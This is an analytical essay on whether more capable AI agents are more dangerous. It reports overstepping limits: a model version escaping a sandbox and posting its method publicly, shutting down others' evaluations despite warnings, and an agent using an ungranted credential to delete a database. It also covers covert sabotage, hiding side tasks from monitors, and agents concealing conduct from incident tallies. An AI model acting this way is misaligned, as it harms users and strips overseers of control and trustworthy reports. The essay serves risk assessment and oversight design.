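A large jump in capability weakens the argument in two ways. First, step 4 becomes less certain because the new model resembles the old ones less. Anthropic therefore gives the argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases. Second, the new model's own record becomes weaker evidence about its successor, because a model that is better at hiding its behavior can be dangerous and still look safe.

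According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote in August that one of its newer internal models was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but the jump was smaller than the one to Mythos Preview. That makes step 4 easier to defend for the internal model, but not step 1, because the model would now be compared with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 rather than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic accepts that, in principle, a model might decide it can't risk being caught and do nothing noticeable for many months. It thinks this is very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because it would have expected to see some clumsier failures first. A model might also misbehave only in rare circumstances. Millions of ordinary sessions may never produce those circumstances, so a clean record is weak evidence of what the model would do in them.

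### Was Hugging Face the last warning?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argued in August 2026 that it might be the last major warning before agents become able to hide such conduct. She thought the agents could easily have deceived people but made little effort to because they were focused on the automated scorer. She expected the most advanced agents to be able to run secretly inside an AI company within about six months. Such agents could then interfere with the company's monitoring and draw newer models into their group. She did not predict that AI would take control of the world within those six months.

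However, every known incident was caught, and most did little damage. AISI found no harm from its agents' actions, and Anthropic says the false police tip and the other incidents it identified had "minimal real-world impact". Developers can also search detailed records of what each agent did, even months after the event, whereas investigators of older accidents often had no such records.

As with lists of older accidents, an incident becomes known only when someone catches it. The statement that every known incident was caught would therefore be true whether agents caused 40 incidents and developers found them all, or agents caused 400 and developers found only 40.

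The same selection effect weakens the evidence that agents seldom hide what they do. Developers found many of the known incidents by reading transcripts, which works best when the transcripts are honest. A list compiled this way will include few successful concealments, even if many occurred.

The known cases seem incomplete. Anthropic's first scan missed the January break-in. TechRadar's contributor counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, but estimates from his own tally that the total is probably more than 80. The OECD acknowledges that the news reports its AI incident monitor relies on capture only part of what happens, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

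Two independent searches would give a rough estimate of how many incidents each one misses. Suppose one team finds 30 incidents and another finds 40, with 24 on both lists. The first team found 24 of the second team's 40, or 60%, which suggests that its 30 incidents are about 60% of a total of 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing from both. This estimate would be too low if some incidents were hard for both teams to find, as successfully concealed ones would be.

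Developers can also plant known misbehaviour and count how much of it a monitor finds. When Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on a set of realistic cheats, that part detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a severe alert. This supports the reply better than any list of caught incidents, because Anthropic knew how many cheats there were. However, the test covers only the kinds of cheating Anthropic thought to include.

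Cotra's argument is also hard to test, because if no major incident comes to light in the next year, that could mean agents have become either safer or better at hiding. The Medicare break-in and the false police tip became public after she wrote, but both agents had acted before then, so these incidents don't show whether newer agents are harder to catch. The published tests give her forecast limited support. Mythos Preview was better at hiding than its predecessors in one test, but its success rate was low, and it did worse than Opus 4.6 in another.

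### Rules for recording incidents

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the two kinds of event that companies would record under these practices.

A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits on its task or people's ability to oversee it. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An agent's failed attempt to find a way out of its sandbox would probably count as a near-miss. Recording near-misses would make it easier to estimate how often agents test their limits, because failed attempts would be counted too, although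 any that nobody noticed would still be missing.

Several recommended practices address slow monitoring. Companies should watch agents in real time and place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches somewhere it shouldn't be. Companies should also notify the owners of any system an agent compromises. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have done so as soon as its security team had recorded the break-in.

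Other practices deal with concealment:

- Agents should have no access to the monitoring software or its logs.
- Companies should keep time-stamped records that are hard to tamper with and that cover the agent's actions and written reasoning.
- People should verify the key facts of an incident, and AI models from a different family should cross-check them.
- After an incident in training, companies should avoid corrections that would make future misbehaviour harder to detect.

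Companies should also have a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This is sensible because a failed monitor produces no alerts, just like a working one that has found nothing wrong.

The practices ask companies to inform the public "as early as feasible" where appropriate, which leaves the developer much discretion. Evidence can also be lost before a late notice arrives. TechRadar's contributor points out that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. If the Australian agency had kept its logs for that long, OpenAI's email would have left it six days to save its records of the break-in. With the same limit, the companies that Gemini broke into in May would have lost their records before Google confirmed what had happened. The contributor's company sells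 security services, but short log retention would be a problem regardless.

The definition of a control incident also excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an agent reads. This distinction can help investigators find the right cause, but they may not know the cause when they first see the damage. A contributor to Eurasia Review therefore recommends that reports separate what the agent did from what researchers think it intended, and that investigators not accept the agent's explanation in place of logs. At PocketOS, the agent gave a reason for the deletion in its confession, but only Railway's records could confirm which command it had sent.

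## Can a better-behaved system still be more dangerous?

In April 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. But Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. If both claims are true, the reassuring argument is incomplete, because an agent can make fewer errors and still do more harm.

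### The mountain guide

Anthropic compares a better-behaved but more dangerous system to a careful, experienced mountain guide. The guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs in more remote places, which can add more risk than the guide's care removes.

Anthropic gives three reasons why this could also happen with AI models. Each affects a different part of the formula for expected harm.

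- A more capable model can do more damage when it acts badly, which raises the loss.
- It often solves problems in ways that ordinary users wouldn't expect, so casual checks are more likely to miss an error.
- People give it more independence and more powerful tools, and watch it less. This raises both the number of consequential actions and the chance that nothing stops a bad one.

Some incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview fit this account. A researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation on a server. It shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a test, a simulated user told another version to escape from a sandbox and message a researcher. It did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. A weaker model would probably have failed to escape, so it would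 have had no method to post.

Anthropic says that even these early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6, and attributes their extra risk to their greater abilities and new uses. But a few striking incidents don't show how much worse the typical failure has become, and Anthropic gives no figures for the damage per failure.

Good average behaviour can also hide bad behaviour in particular situations. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview records in which it already seemed to be partway through sabotaging research. It continued the sabotage about twice as often as earlier models. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) points out that most of this sabotage was covert. The model did not start any sabotage on its own in these tests.

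Verma and Tkeshelashvili consider the guide comparison faulty because climbers choose their guide and can stay off the mountain. They think people's relationship to AI is more like that of passengers to an airliner. They are right about many of the people harmed. The car rental customers whose bookings disappeared had not chosen PocketOS's coding agent. But PocketOS did choose it, and a company that uses an agent can still refuse to give it riskier tasks.

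Airlines carry more than ten times as many passengers as they did in the early 1970s, yet fewer people die in airline crashes each year. So the airliner comparison doesn't show that greater use must bring greater danger, either.

### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic also rates the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. The ratings exclude honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. If an agent deleted a live database that it mistook for a test copy, the ratings would not change, although most companies have reason to expect this kind of accident.

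*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk from the models in use that summer as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It explained that the model was more capable than its predecessors and worked more independently. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it considered tolerable for this model but not for much more capable ones.

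The rating stayed at "very low" in early summer. The summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 initially gave it as "low", but Anthropic corrected this on 25 June to match the detailed assessment. Anthropic also rated Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, "very low", though higher than earlier Sonnet models.

Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in a report published on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. On 1 September, it kept that rating for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said it had made the August change because it was less certain after the incidents in cybersecurity tests, and that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

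The April rating fits the guide comparison because Anthropic tied the higher risk to ability and independence. The August change supports it less, since Anthropic had become less sure of its evidence and had not measured an increase in danger. The ratings are also Anthropic's judgements of its own products and don't correspond to published probabilities.

In April, Anthropic also concluded that it would have to improve its safeguards faster as capability grew, because it expected to give a higher risk rating to a much more capable model with the same tendencies.

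Later results show how hard it can be for a monitor to keep up with a more capable agent. LinuxArena, like SHADE-Arena, tests how well a model can hide a side task from a monitor. Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time against the monitor Anthropic used in April. By September, Anthropic had built its monitor on a stronger model. Mythos 5.1 succeeded against the new monitor 13.9% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and 22% when it did not.

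Safeguards have helped with more ordinary failures. Anthropic saw fewer reckless actions when it used Mythos 5.1 internally, and credits both the model's behaviour and tighter controls on destructive tools. The largest group of remaining problems involved the model destroying its own work.

### How much extra use would cancel the improvement?

In Anthropic's simulated test of destructive actions, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time and Mythos Preview 0.8%, a roughly 31-fold drop. If errors in ordinary work fell by the same factor, total harm would rise only if the other three quantities in the formula together grew more than 31-fold.

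That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the three quantities multiply. Suppose a firm gives the new agent eight times as many tasks, its staff check less carefully, so an error is twice as likely to get through, and the agent's wider access doubles the harm each such error does. These changes alone would multiply total harm by 32 (8 × 2 × 2), which slightly more than cancels the improvement.

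The break-even point also depends heavily on the test.

| Comparison | Failure rate | Growth that would cancel the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, simulated business systems | 25.0% to 0.8% | About 31-fold |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, same test | 8.2% to 0.8% | About 10-fold |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, sessions where a model had already gone wrong | 40–48% to 18–25% | About twofold |

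The first two rows also count runs where the agent's only failure was giving up too early. An agent that rarely encounters the situations in the third row would do better in ordinary use than the twofold figure suggests.

Little public data shows how much more independence people now give their agents. Anthropic says its staff often used Mythos Preview with more access and less human contact than earlier models, but it doesn't say how much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) gives some figures for its coding tool, Claude Code:

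- New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.
- Among the very longest stretches of uninterrupted work, the typical length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.
- Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

The first two changes are each roughly a doubling, far short of 31-fold, but neither measures how many tasks people give agents or how much those agents could destroy. The third suggests that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with a different kind of supervision, so a rise in automatic approval overstates the loss of oversight. Without figures for the number of tasks and the loss per failure, nobody can tell from public data whether total harm has risen or fallen.

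Firms may also care about the size of each loss, not just the total. A hundred losses of $1,000 cost as much as one loss of $100,000, but a small firm might survive the small losses and not the large one. Frequent small losses also give staff a chance to learn what goes wrong.

### People who seldom have to step in

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why reliable machines can leave people badly prepared for failures. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators to watch the system and take over when it fails. To take over, operators need skills that fade without practice, and they need to know what the process is doing, which they learn by running it. Watching is also difficult, because even motivated people struggle to pay attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

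Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to intervene.

The same could happen to a developer who has approved 500 sensible commands from an agent and barely reads the next one. Because the agent rarely makes mistakes, the developer would be more likely to miss one. That would cancel part of the benefit of the lower error rate, even if the firm gave the agent no extra work or access.

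Experiments give this theory some support. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments. More automation improved performance in routine operation, but people did worse when the automation failed and were less aware of the situation. These problems were most likely to appear when a system went from analysing information to selecting actions. Capable agents are on the riskier side of that line because they choose how to carry out a task.

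In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find this trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the effect. Training may also explain the result, since nuclear operators regularly practise for rare emergencies. If so, the result would support Bainbridge's remedy, but it would give little reassurance to a software company whose staff have never practised taking over from an agent.

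### An outage that agents make worse

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, applies similar reasoning to AI agents in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, published on Surfing Complexity. He is responding to Boris Tane, who has started a company to put agents on call and proposes that they investigate alarms, fix what they can and wake a person only when they are stuck.

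Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but it requires agents that can change live systems without permission. His forecast concerns the first outage that is too complicated for them:

1. The agents try to repair the system and make the problem worse.
2. They keep trying, and people join only after several failed repairs.
3. Those people have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed.
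4. They may also have to fight agents that are still making changes.

Tane's plan relies on an agent recognising when it cannot handle a problem. Some newer models are better at recognising impossible tasks, but a difficult repair may look possible until it fails. A firm could reduce the risk by having separate software call a person after the first failed repair, whatever the agent concludes.

A reader of Hochstein's post points out that Knight Capital's engineers made their accident worse in much the same way. Another reader describes simple scripts that restart a failed service, which hides why it failed. Neither problem is new, but an agent can attempt many more kinds of repair than a restart script and leave people with more changes to untangle. Hochstein gives no date or probability, so his forecast describes how an accident could unfold, not how likely it is. It also leaves out the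 outages that agents would fix before a person could start work on them.

### Does capability magnify an agent's faults?

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, describe capability as magnifying an agent's underlying safety profile. They gave eight models 53 simulated tools and 375 harmful tasks, many disguised as legitimate work. They recorded how often each model refused and what share of the harmful steps it carried out.

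Their main evidence is the contrast between two large versions of Qwen3, the most capable models in the study. The last column below is the share of harmful steps divided by the share of tasks the model did not refuse.

| Model | Tasks refused | Harmful steps carried out, all tasks | Harmful steps carried out when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (large) | 74% | 24% | About 95% |
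| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (large) | 27% | 69% | About 95% |
| Qwen3-32B (small) | 16% | 79% | About 94% |

The two large models show that high capability can go with either good or bad behaviour. But the small model did the most harm, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of capability as a magnifier. When they didn't refuse, all three models carried out nearly every harmful step, so the differences in harm come almost entirely from how often they refused.

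Another of the study's findings better supports the guide comparison. Some models seemed safer on longer tasks, apparently because they couldn't complete them. A more capable model would not have that safeguard. But capability can also help. About three-quarters of GPT-5's refusals came after it had started work, and it carried out only 14% of the harmful steps.

Ma and colleagues tested harmful requests, so their results provide little evidence about accidents during legitimate work. The models also date from 2025, and the tools did no real damage, so the study can't show whether a stronger agent's failures do more harm.

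### The record of driverless cars

Waymo's driverless cars are the best evidence that a capable system can take on much more work and remain safer. A peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, covers 56.7 million miles that the cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, than estimated for human drivers in the same areas.

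At that rate, people would have to travel about 6.7 times as far (1 ÷ 0.15) to have as many serious crashes as they would with human drivers. Waymo's cars mostly replace journeys that someone would have driven anyway, so extra travel is unlikely to cancel out the improvement.

The evidence is weaker for the worst outcomes. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. This is the rule of three again, applied to a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The published Waymo comparison covers only about a fifth of those 275 million miles, though Waymo has driven much further since. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds and where Waymo opened its service to the public only in November 2025.

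Many cars in a large fleet can also fail at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets. Waymo said the cars had sent its remote staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed. Human drivers make separate decisions, so they are less likely to get stuck together. Crashes per mile don't measure the risk of these simultaneous failures.

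Still, Waymo's record shows that the guide comparison doesn't always hold. The cars became better drivers, but the damage one crash could do stayed much the same because it depends on a car's weight and speed. Waymo also chooses which roads the cars may use, and a car can't give itself access to a closed road or switch to a faster vehicle. A company can similarly widen an agent's access in steps, with tests before each one. But the agent at PocketOS found a credential that nobody had given it for the task, so a company also has to make sure that its agent can't widen its own access.
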